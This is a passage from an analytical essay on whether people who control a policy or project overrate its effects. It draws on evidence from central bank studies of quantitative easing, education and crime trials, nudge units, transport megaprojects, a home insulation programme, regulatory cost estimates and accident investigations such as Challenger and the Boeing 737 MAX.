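Central bankers may report larger effects because their employers reward them for it. Fabo and colleagues looked at 33 cases in which a researcher who had studied QE stayed in central banking and had a recorded career update within five years. When a researcher's estimate of the peak effect on output was one standard deviation higher, their next career move was better by 0.59 of a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist.

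This evidence is fragile. The link was no longer significant when Fabo and colleagues included authors with no recorded update, and they found no significant link with estimated effects on inflation. Weale and Wieladek did not dispute the career result, but their way of calculating uncertainty gave p-values of 0.10 for the peak effect on output and 0.24 for the effect at the end of the period studied. Authors might also earn promotions through hard work or talent unrelated to the size of their estimates.

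Managers can influence research more directly. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 54 central banks, and 24 replied. Managers at least sometimes assigned research topics at 17 of those banks and reviewed draft papers at 21, including nine where they reviewed every draft. At eight banks, the board at least sometimes had to approve papers for release.

Eighteen of the 24 banks at least sometimes refused to release a paper because its results were "not robust or not significant". Holding back fragile results is sensible, but holding back insignificant ones would also remove studies that found QE did little. That could help explain why every central bank study found a significant effect on output. The survey can't show that this happened to any QE study, and the banks that replied overlapped only modestly with those whose staff wrote the 54 studies.

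The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, is part of the system of central banks that carried out QE in the euro area, but its leaders publicly opposed the policy. Its studies therefore offer a way to separate an institution's role in a policy from its opinion of it. Studies with Bundesbank authors estimated peak effects on output that were 0.88 percentage points smaller than academics' estimates, while other central banks in the euro area estimated effects 0.44 points larger than academics did. If that difference is real, researchers' estimates follow their managers' views, whether favourable or not. However, only two of the Bundesbank studies covered output, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

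If control itself raises estimates, central bankers should estimate larger effects for their own bank's QE than for another bank's. Fabo and colleagues tested this by comparing estimates for different countries within the same study, and found no support for it. Most studies covered only one country, so the test could have missed a real difference. Still, the result fits better with central bankers having faith in QE generally than with their favouring the programmes they ran themselves. That faith need not come from the job, since economists who believe monetary policy is powerful may be more likely to join a central bank.

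Nobody knows the true effect of QE, so the gap doesn't show which group is wrong. Central bankers may overrate QE, academics may underrate it, or both.

### Developers who test their own school programmes

Education research allows a closer comparison because developers and outsiders often test the same programme. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (2020), Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared studies that a programme's developer had carried out or paid for with independent studies of the same programme. They used data from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government service that reviews evaluations of educational programmes. Effects were on average 1.7 times as large in the developers' studies, after adjusting for other differences between studies.

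If independent researchers found that a reading programme raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations, the developer's study would typically find 0.17. A school that compared the developer's figure for one programme with an independent figure for another could easily choose the less effective programme.

Developers may withhold disappointing results, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of this. An independent researcher usually has a government or charitable funder who expects a report whatever the result, but a developer can leave an unwelcome study unpublished or omit the outcomes that didn't improve. In either case, the average of the published figures may be too high even if each figure is accurate.

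The choice of test also affects the estimate. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) used data from the same service to compare tests written by people who might have a stake in the programme with tests written by others. Average effects were larger on the first group's tests. The gap did not appear to be explained by differences in study quality, pupils, programme type or how faithfully schools carried out the programme. The two kinds of test seemed to measure partly different skills, with little overlap.

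*Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports that several earlier reviews found effects about twice as large on researchers' own tests as on independently developed ones. Gilbert and Soland's own analysis of 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials found a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. They used pupils' answers to individual questions to check whether a few questions accounted for the larger effects. Effects tended to be larger when a programme helped much more with some questions than with others, but allowing for this reduced the gap only to 0.12.

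Gilbert and Soland cite a trial in which removing one test question reduced the estimated effect by 40%. A researcher who designs a vocabulary course and then writes the test will naturally ask about words the course taught. Pupils may have learned those words, so the estimate is not wrong, but it becomes misleading when an education ministry uses it to forecast scores on a national reading test, where most of the words are different. The developer and the ministry then mean different things by the programme's effect, so their estimates can differ without either being overconfident.

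### When developers deliver the programme better

Across hundreds of crime prevention trials, programmes have tended to look more effective when the evaluators were closely involved in running them. Criminologists have debated why. The *cynical view* is that people who developed a programme bias its evaluation in its favour. The *high-fidelity view* offers another innocent explanation, that they make sure staff carry out the programme properly, so it actually works better.

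If the cynical view is right, the developer's estimate of efficacy is too high even for a well-run programme. If the high-fidelity view is right, the estimate is accurate for a well-run programme, but a ministry would be making a delivery error if it expected overworked staff across the country to get the same results.

The association may also arise before a trial begins, because developers may choose to work with police forces or agencies that already seem competent, as Sherman and Strang (2009) point out in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*. The agency's competence, rather than the developers' involvement, would then explain the good delivery. The association is also not universal, since police programmes have not looked more effective when researchers were more involved.

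Sherman and Strang also argue that independence can create bias. An evaluator may enjoy exposing a popular programme, or expect a negative result to attract more attention. Their example is a 1970s experiment in Kansas City, whose evaluators reported that changing the amount of police patrol had no effect on crime. Robbery was substantially lower where there were more patrols, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. A later trial with 110 high-crime locations found that patrols did reduce crime. The example shows that a small trial can lead evaluators to dismiss a useful programme, but it doesn't prove that the Kansas City evaluators wanted that result.

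Sherman and Strang's main counterexample comes from 12 randomised trials that they designed or directed. The trials tested restorative justice, a process in which offenders and victims discuss a crime and how to repair the harm. Independent evaluators analysed eight of the trials and found more benefit than Sherman and Strang found in the other four. In their first report on those four trials, held in Canberra, Australia, Sherman and Strang judged that only one had reduced reoffending. In seven British trials, a team led by Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University found 27% fewer reconvictions overall.

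But the developers had some influence on the British evaluation. After reading a draft, Sherman argued that counting how many people reoffended was biased against the programme, and recommended counting reconvictions instead. Shapland added that analysis, which produced the 27% figure. The suggestion may well have improved the report, and inviting comments from developers was normal practice, but an interested party still helped choose the measure behind the most favourable independent finding. Sherman and Strang doubt that reviewers can reliably classify evaluators as insiders or outsiders, and note that written reports almost never include this kind of history.

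### Government units that kept every result

A *nudge* is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves the options and financial incentives largely unchanged. Many governments have set up teams to design and test nudges. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the results of every trial that two such teams in the United States ran from 2015 to July 2019. The teams were the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which worked with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities.

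DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these trials with 26 from academic papers. All the trials measured whether people did something, such as getting a vaccine or paying a fine on time. The table's "smallest detectable effect" is the smallest increase a typical trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| | Academic papers | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
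| Smallest detectable effect, percentage points | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Average share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge, percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The government teams had an interest in showing that nudges work, yet the average effect in their trials was about a sixth of that in the academic trials. The academics were not entirely outsiders either, since researchers who publish a nudge trial have usually helped design the nudge. More importantly, the teams kept a record of every trial, while journals publish only those that researchers write up and editors accept.

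That selection can greatly inflate the results of small trials, even if everyone analyses their data honestly. With the smallest detectable effect at 6.3 points, a trial's standard error is about 2.25 points. The estimate must then exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Suppose every nudge has a true effect of 1.4 points and journals publish only significant increases. About 9% of the small trials will qualify. With φ and Φ as in the calculation of the optimizer's curse, their average estimate will be

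1.4 + 2.25 × φ(1.34) / [1 − Φ(1.34)] ≈ 5.5

The published effect is therefore about four times the true one. Trials as large as the government teams' have a standard error of about 0.29 points, so nearly all of them would give a significant result and the published average would stay at about 1.4.

The academic papers show clear signs of this kind of selection. DellaVigna and Linos took the strongest result in each paper and found more than four times as many just above the usual threshold for significance as just below it. The government trials showed no such jump. They estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published. Correcting for this lowered the average academic effect to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

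The nudges also differed. Academics more often approached people face to face, while the government teams relied more on letters and emails. In the 2022 *Econometrica* version, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academic involvement did not seem to matter, since in the 2020 version the average effect was 1.0 point both in the federal trials that academics helped run and in all the federal trials.

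### What people expected the nudges to do

DellaVigna and Linos also asked researchers and nudge practitioners to predict the average effect in the government trials before seeing the results. The median forecast across everyone was 4 points, nearly three times the actual 1.4. The median among practitioners was 1.95.

The practitioners guessed about 0.55 points too high, but they came much closer than forecasters in general. If running an intervention made people overrate it, the practitioners should have been the most optimistic. They may have had an advantage, since some could have seen results from the government trials or similar ones. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that the other forecasters relied too much on published studies without allowing for unpublished failures.

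## Projects and regulations: promised results against measured ones

Most people who guessed the nudges' average effect had little stake in the answer. A promoter who wants to build a railway, or an agency that wants to insulate homes, has to promise a result before getting funding. Outsiders can later compare that promise with the final cost or the metered gas use. The promoter or agency also controls much of what happens in between, so these records are a good place to look for insiders who overrate their own plans.

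### Costs and passengers

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when governments or investors decided to build them. The projects were in 20 countries, opened between 1927 and 1998, and cost about $90 billion in total. After adjusting for inflation, 86% of them cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

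| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 30 |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used every project for which they could find reliable figures, rather than a random sample. They suspect that managers with bad records are less willing to release their figures. A group of Swedish road projects whose figures came from the national auditor had larger overruns than the other roads, which supports that suspicion.

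Railways also attracted far fewer passengers than their promoters promised. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compares forecast and actual first-year traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects. Rail lines carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast on average, or 39.5% fewer if two unusual German lines are included. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual traffic, so the system opened with spare carriages parked in the depot and platforms too long for its trains.

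A railway that costs 44.7% more than planned and carries 51.4% fewer people costs 1.447/0.486, or about three times as much per passenger as its promoter said it would. (The two averages come from different sets of projects, so this is only a rough guide.)

Without the line there would be no passengers, so the baseline is zero. The shortfall in passengers is therefore an efficacy error, unless the operator ran fewer trains than planned, which would be a delivery error. The efficacy term also includes the effect of a slump in the local economy, just as it includes the effect of steel prices on construction costs.

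The road forecasts erred in the other direction. Traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average, though half of the forecasts were off by more than 20% one way or the other. In Denmark, traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and forecasters adjusted their models on the wrong assumption that the fall would last. Within a decade, the typical error of Danish forecasts went from 3% to 55%. This was mostly a baseline error, since the forecasters misjudged how much Danes would drive in general. Underestimating traffic also gave road builders no obvious advantage, because a road is easier to justify if it is expected to be busy.

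### Which estimate to start from

The size of a project's cost overrun depends heavily on which of its many estimates the analyst compares with the final cost. Eliasson found that the estimated cost of Swedish projects rose by almost 60% on average between their first appearance in the national plan and the point when they were ready for construction. For the 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average only 4% above the government's estimate at the go-ahead, and the median difference was 1%. A project that followed both averages would start at 100, reach about 160 by the go-ahead and finish at about 166, which is an overrun of 66% against the first estimate and 4% against the later one.

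According to *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003), the managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, two of Scandinavia's largest projects, wanted costs measured against a later budget. That budget was drawn up after politicians had approved design changes, some for environmental protection, and after the project companies had taken charge. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors refused because they wanted to know whether the people who decided to build had good information at the time.

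The later budget is a fair test of the managers, who shouldn't have to answer for changes that politicians ordered, but the earlier estimate is a better test of the promise that won approval. It can be hard, though, to say when the decision took place. Sweden's formal go-ahead comes at the end of planning, but the government so rarely cancels a project that in practice it decides years earlier, on much rougher figures.

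Estimates of the average overrun vary widely between studies, partly for this reason. Eliasson cites averages of 8% for Norwegian roads and 135% for roads funded by American development aid. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that overruns were no more common than underruns, although the projects that overran cost an average of 41.3% more than estimated.

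The Swedish figures also fit poorly with the idea that control makes forecasters too hopeful. The Swedish Transport Administration plans the national projects and has them built, and its control is probably greatest once construction starts. Yet its forecasts at that stage are nearly right on average. Eliasson points out that the agency has no particular reason to understate a project's cost, because its budget depends on total infrastructure spending. Towns and companies that want a project do have a reason to understate its cost, and they lobby for it early.

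However, some of that late accuracy may come from managers' control over the project. Eliasson observes that project managers treat the estimate as a budget and have little incentive to look for savings while costs are below it. A project that could have cost 90 may cost 100 because the estimate was 100.

### Lies, hopes and changes of plan

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002 that lying best explained cost overruns. They argued that honest mistakes would make some estimates too high and others too low, and would shrink as methods improved, but most estimates were too low and had not become more accurate over 70 years. They rejected optimism as the main cause because a whole profession would have had to keep fooling itself for decades. But promoters had much to gain from low estimates and were rarely punished for them.

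The most direct evidence Flyvbjerg and colleagues cited came from Martin Wachs, who interviewed planners, engineers and economists about American transit projects. Many told Wachs they had had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted it built. Wachs studied only a few projects and called most of the evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also said they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

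Some forecasters said they kept cost estimates low to save public money, since contractors who see a generous budget will spend it. They were using the forecast to influence the result, like the central bank that publishes a low inflation forecast to restrain wages. So their private estimates of the cost could have been accurate.

Private promoters have similar incentives. When Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, sold shares in 1987, it told investors in its prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the original figure as the best possible outcome, which investors could easily have mistaken for the average one.

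Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two Australian academics, reject this whole account. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), they call the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports that they divide the field into "evolutionists", who think costs rise because a project's scope and definition change between conception and completion, and "psycho-strategists" such as Flyvbjerg, who blame bias and deception. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, quotes them as saying that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations.

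The evolutionists are describing what would be called delivery errors in a policy forecast, because the builders did more than they had planned. Suppose a promoter plans 50 kilometres of track at $20 million each and builds 55 at $24 million. The cost rises from $1,000 million to $1,320 million, an overrun of 32%. Ten percentage points come from the extra length, 20 from the higher price per kilometre, and 2 from paying the higher price on the extra length. Only the higher price per kilometre can be evidence that the promoter misjudged how cheaply it could build.

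Real changes to a project are harder to classify. During planning, the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences. A defender of the original estimate can argue that it was for a different, less safe railway. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work they know they will need, then add it gradually once the project is secure. If the planners knew that the line would need fences, leaving them out made the estimate false, even though the accounts would list the fences as a change of scope.

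Eliasson found that Swedish planning documents at best list what planners added or removed and rarely give the cost of those changes. Without those figures, nobody can work out how much of the 60% rise came from larger projects and how much from higher prices for the same work.

Eliasson also found that most Swedish projects had modest cost increases and a few had enormous ones. Early estimates were close to the most common outcome, which is lower than the average when costs are skewed this way, so overruns could occur without lies, optimism or any change of plan. Suppose a tunnel has a 60% chance of costing 100, a 30% chance of costing 130 and a 10% chance of costing 300 because the rock is bad. An engineer who estimates 100 has correctly named the most likely cost, but tunnels like this will cost 129 on average.

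According to Eliasson, Flyvbjerg's more recent work emphasizes optimism instead of lying. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) object to that explanation too, arguing in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rests on flawed methods.

### The projects nobody built

All of these studies cover only projects that had already been selected, so the optimizer's curse can affect their results. Suppose ten proposals would each cost 100, and honest but imprecise estimators put five at 80 and five at 120. A ministry with money for five picks the five with the lower estimates, and each overruns by 25%. The other five would have finished 17% under their estimates, but nobody builds them, so the public record shows five overruns out of five.

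Selection explains why the bias could last for 70 years among honest forecasters. It could also explain why roads overran less than railways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that American cities compete for federal transit grants, while states receive most highway money by formula. They suggest that highway officials therefore have less reason to lie. But when there is less competition, fewer rival projects are rejected, so selection would produce the same difference.

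Selection explains railways' cost overruns better than their shortfall in passengers. In a simulation by Eliasson and Fosgerau, forecast errors had a standard deviation of 40% and a tenth of proposals were approved. The approved projects' costs were underestimated by almost 40%, close to the overrun on real railways, and their benefits were overestimated by almost 30%. Measured the same way, real forecasts of rail passengers were too high by 106%, or by 65% when two German lines are included. To produce errors that large, the original forecasts would have to be much noisier than in the simulation, or biased before selection.

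Road traffic forecasts were slightly too low, which counts against both selection and lying as explanations, since either should make forecasts too high. But if forecasters generally underestimated how much people would drive, that could have hidden the effect of either one.

### Home insulation in Michigan

Energy-saving programmes allow a cleaner test, because some homes receive the improvements and similar homes do not. Since 1976, the American government's Weatherization Assistance Program has paid for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in more than seven million low-income homes. Local agencies, mostly non-profits, inspect each home and enter its details into a program called NEAT, which predicts how much energy each improvement would save. The agencies may install only improvements with predicted savings of at least a dollar for every dollar spent.

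Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested these predictions in Michigan. They could not turn eligible families away from a federal programme, so they randomly chose about a quarter of 34,161 households and encouraged them to apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 home visits, phoned repeatedly and helped with the paperwork. The home improvements were free and worth about $5,000, but only about 6% of the encouraged households received them, compared with 1% of the rest.

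Since chance decided which households received encouragement, any later difference in energy use between the two groups should come from the extra 5% who took part. The effect on those households is

(difference in average energy use) / (difference in share taking part)

If the work cut a home's energy use by 20%, the average for the encouraged group would be only about 1% lower, and dividing by 0.05 gives back the 20%. This calculation assumes that encouragement changed energy use only by getting people into the programme. Fowlie and colleagues found no change in consumption among encouraged households that never took part.

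The estimated saving was about 20%, or 17 million British thermal units a year. The NEAT projection for the same homes was 56 million, so they achieved about 30% of the projected saving. They saved about $232 a year instead of the projected $653. This share is higher, at 36%, because electricity costs more than gas and the forecasts for it were less inflated. The improvements cost $4,585 on average, and the savings over their expected life were worth about half of that. If the families had paid for the work themselves, they would have earned a return of −2.3% a year instead of the projected 12%.

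Fowlie and colleagues also compared improved homes with those of other applicants, without randomisation, and found savings of 8% to 10%, which is lower than their randomised estimate.

### Where the missing savings went

Some of the shortfall came from the baseline. NEAT overestimated how much gas these homes used before the work by more than 25%. Unlike in the simple formula for forecast errors, this baseline mistake also changed the predicted effect, because the software calculates savings from its estimate of how leaky the house is. If projected savings rise in proportion to estimated use, correcting a 25% overestimate would lower the forecast from 56 to about 45 million units, removing 11 of the missing 39 million.

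Little of the shortfall appears to come from the *rebound effect*, in which families use cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer. Surveyors visited homes on cold days with thermometers and found improved homes 0.65°F warmer, a difference that could easily be chance. That much extra warmth would cost about $6.50 over a six-month winter, while the shortfall was about $420 a year. Even a ten-degree rise would account for less than a quarter of the shortfall.

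Poor workmanship would be a delivery error, because the home would not have received the improvement assumed in NEAT's projection. The agencies' job reports showed that contractors had installed the recommended measures, and homes served by experienced contractors came no closer to their projected savings than other homes. Fowlie and colleagues concluded that NEAT itself was the most likely source of the shortfall. But their measure of experience was imperfect, and experienced contractors can still do poor work.

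In a later study, *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (2023), Christensen, Francisco and colleagues examined the same federal programme in Illinois and found a larger role for workmanship. They attributed up to 41% of the shortfall to errors in the engineering model, especially for wall insulation, 43% to differences in workmanship and 6% to rebound. If Michigan was similar, much of what looks like an efficacy error there came from poor workmanship.

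The agencies that ran the NEAT software stood to gain from high predictions, which allowed them to install more, and they had federal stimulus money to spend by March 2012. Their contracts carried no penalty if the savings failed to appear. But the software applies the same formulas whoever enters the data, and private energy auditors use it too. Fowlie and colleagues cite a study of a Wisconsin programme open to better-off households, where gas savings were 29% of the engineering forecast. The error therefore seems to come from the models, and an outsider who trusted them would have made it too.

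The dollar-for-dollar rule may have added some selection bias. NEAT's errors vary between improvements, and improvements with overestimated savings are more likely to pass the rule.

Most regulators would not have noticed if a utility's projections had been three times too high, and the utility would have gone on meeting its targets. Fowlie and colleagues cite a 2012 survey which found that regulators in 81% of American states with substantial energy-saving programmes used engineering projections to calculate how much energy the programmes had saved.

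The Department of Energy also evaluated the federal programme, which it runs, and credited the typical home's improvements with nearly $5,000 in benefits from fewer deaths. Fowlie and colleagues traced this figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The evaluators had used a series of assumptions to convert the answers into deaths avoided, without testing whether chance could explain the result. They also left out any harm from the higher levels of radon and formaldehyde that other researchers had measured in improved homes.

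### Costs that regulators overestimated

American agencies usually have to publish estimates of the costs and benefits of major regulations they propose. Like railway promoters, they gain from low cost estimates and high benefit estimates, which help a rule survive review, but their record on costs doesn't fit that incentive.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares forecasts with later results for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules. Agencies overestimated the total cost more often than they underestimated it. Their estimates of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were often accurate, and for rules from the two main American agencies, overestimates and underestimates of unit cost were about equally common. Agencies made larger errors in predicting how much effect the rules would have, because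 they misjudged what firms would have done without the rule and because not every firm complied.

For example, suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to remove 100 tons of pollution each, at $50 a ton. It forecasts a cost of $5 million and a reduction of 100,000 tons. But 200 factories would have cleaned up anyway, and another 100 ignore the rule. The other 700 remove 70,000 tons at a cost of $3.5 million. The agency has overestimated both costs and benefits by 43%, even though it was right about the cost per ton and the reduction at each complying factory. The whole overestimate comes from counting the 200 factories, which is a baseline error, and the 100, which is a delivery error.

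Some rules, such as those that let firms trade pollution permits, give firms a financial reason to cut pollution and let them choose how. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit of pollution cut under these rules, and new technology appears to be an important reason. The agencies had underrated their own rules, because firms found cheaper ways to cut pollution than the regulators had expected.

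Agencies that overestimate both the costs and the benefits of a rule can still make it look better than it is if they overestimate the benefits more. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal rules, examined 47 rules in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both, but benefits more than costs. Harrington examined a larger set of rules in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and found no clear bias in the ratio of benefits to costs.

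## Safety assessments examined after accidents

Gas meter readings show within a year or two whether insulation saves as much as its promoter promised, but a safeguard against a rare disaster may go decades without a real test. The operator therefore has to argue beforehand that the safeguard will work. If the disaster happens anyway, investigators can compare that argument with what went wrong.

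### How operators argue that a hazard is under control

*CAP 760* (2010), guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, divides a safety assessment into seven steps. The operator describes the system, lists its hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each consequence would be. It then judges whether the risks are acceptable, chooses mitigations, and presents its evidence in a safety case. Under UK Ministry of Defence guidance, staff also log every hazard and its mitigations, and mark old hazards as closed instead of deleting them.

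In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. An operator might claim that the casing around the fuel will contain radioactive material during any expected fault. The evidence could be laboratory tests, and the argument would explain why those tests apply to the operator's reactor.

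The operator estimates residual risk by multiplying how often a hazard arises by the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose a pipe leaks fuel once in ten years, and the alarm and the sprinkler each fail one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, an uncontrolled fire should happen once in 1,000 years.

As with stacked filters, the result depends on independence. If the alarm and the sprinkler always failed together, 10% of leaks would cause an uncontrolled fire instead of 1%, or one fire in 100 years. When each safeguard fails with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is

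p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is 0.1, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the share that gets through, from 1% to 1.9%. Adding a third safeguard would reduce the share to 0.1% if all three were independent, but would make no difference if all three always failed together.

ONR expects layers of defence to be as independent as practicable. A common fault it has found is that authors assume early on, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, then treat this as fact in later chapters.

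### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. The safeguard that failed was a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Hot gas had already eroded O-rings on earlier flights. NASA officials accepted this because the erosion had reached only a third of the ring's radius, and in a test the ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep. They called this margin a "safety factor of three".

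The physicist Richard Feynman rejected that reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge carries its expected load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice the predicted value. Gas had also sometimes blown past a ring, so a ring could fail without eroding all the way through.

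Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched one every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines varied almost as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
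| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The outside adviser was the most pessimistic, but the insiders disagreed with one another by a factor of more than 300. Managers had the most authority over the programme and gave the most optimistic estimate, as we would expect if control inflates confidence. Feynman offered two other explanations. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding the programme, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

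The managers also rejected an outside view. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that a rate below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that with people aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

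One accident in 25 flights is strong evidence against the managers' estimate. If it had been right, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in those flights would have been 1 in 4,000, compared with 22% on the engineers' figure. The engineers may also have underestimated the risk. According to a news story on collectSPACE, NASA later calculated that the risk had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA would have had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*, so either it was lucky or the later calculation was too high.

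Feynman found the same gradual loosening of standards in the Shuttle's main engines, even though they had worked. NASA had adopted a rule that let a part fly for only half as long as two test samples had lasted, and American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared, NASA set the limit for some blades at 1,375 seconds of running at full power, the point at which inspectors had first found a crack. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond that limit had cracked. Some people then argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

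The flight software was much better. The four main computers ran identical programs, so they could outvote one with a hardware fault, but a programming mistake would have affected all four. A fifth, independent computer backed them up during ascent and descent. A separate team tested every new version as a hostile customer would, and staff investigated the origin of any error that had survived until then, of which they had found only about six. Feynman saw no sign of people gradually fooling themselves about the software, although managers had suggested cutting back the tests. The same agency could therefore judge one system well and another badly.

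### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably overflowed into a compartment that contained a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the crew could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression.

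The Nimrod already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of it, a Ministry of Defence team finished it in 2005, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, an article in the *London Review of Books*.

The assessors listed the duct as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems never assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and had deliberately not told its customer how many remained. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's former leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

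The rating seemed reasonable mostly because of the aircraft's record. Haddon-Cave described a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But even if the chance of a disaster somewhere in the fleet had been nearly 10% a year, the fleet would have had a 5% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The relevant record was also shorter, because BAE Systems' predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, only 12 years before work on the safety case began. A 12-year record can't rule out an annual risk of 20%.

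In the terms used for policy forecasts, this was mainly a baseline error. The assessors underestimated the danger that existed before anyone added a safeguard, rather than overestimating the effect of a safeguard such as a fire extinguisher. There had been warnings, including a burst duct on another Nimrod in 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

QinetiQ's role shows that a formally independent adviser may add little. Its staff approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry was also QinetiQ's customer, so QinetiQ was an insider under the definition used to compare forecasters.

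### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing had relied on pilots to correct such a fault. According to Flying, an aviation magazine, the company assumed they would easily recognise it as runaway trim, a familiar problem with a standard remedy, so it left out specific training on MCAS.

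The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), an American accident investigator, found that the crews had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed, and that the assessments had not adequately considered what happens when several alarms go off together. The faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS also triggered other warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to respond as quickly as they needed to.

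A safeguard's average success rate can hide this kind of dependence. If pilots correctly handle a fault 99% of the time when it appears alone, but only 80% of the time among other alarms, they will fail 20 times as often in the situation that matters.

Boeing controlled the software but not how a startled crew would react to it, and this efficacy error was about the crew's reaction. The assumption about that reaction also suited the company, since an aircraft that needs less new training is cheaper for airlines to adopt.

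Delegation may have made the mistake harder to catch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, so they may end up checking their colleagues' assumptions. But delegation can't be the whole explanation, because a government inspector who followed the FAA's own guidance could have accepted the same argument. The NTSB noted that this guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions about pilots and gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alarms.

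### The cases nobody investigates

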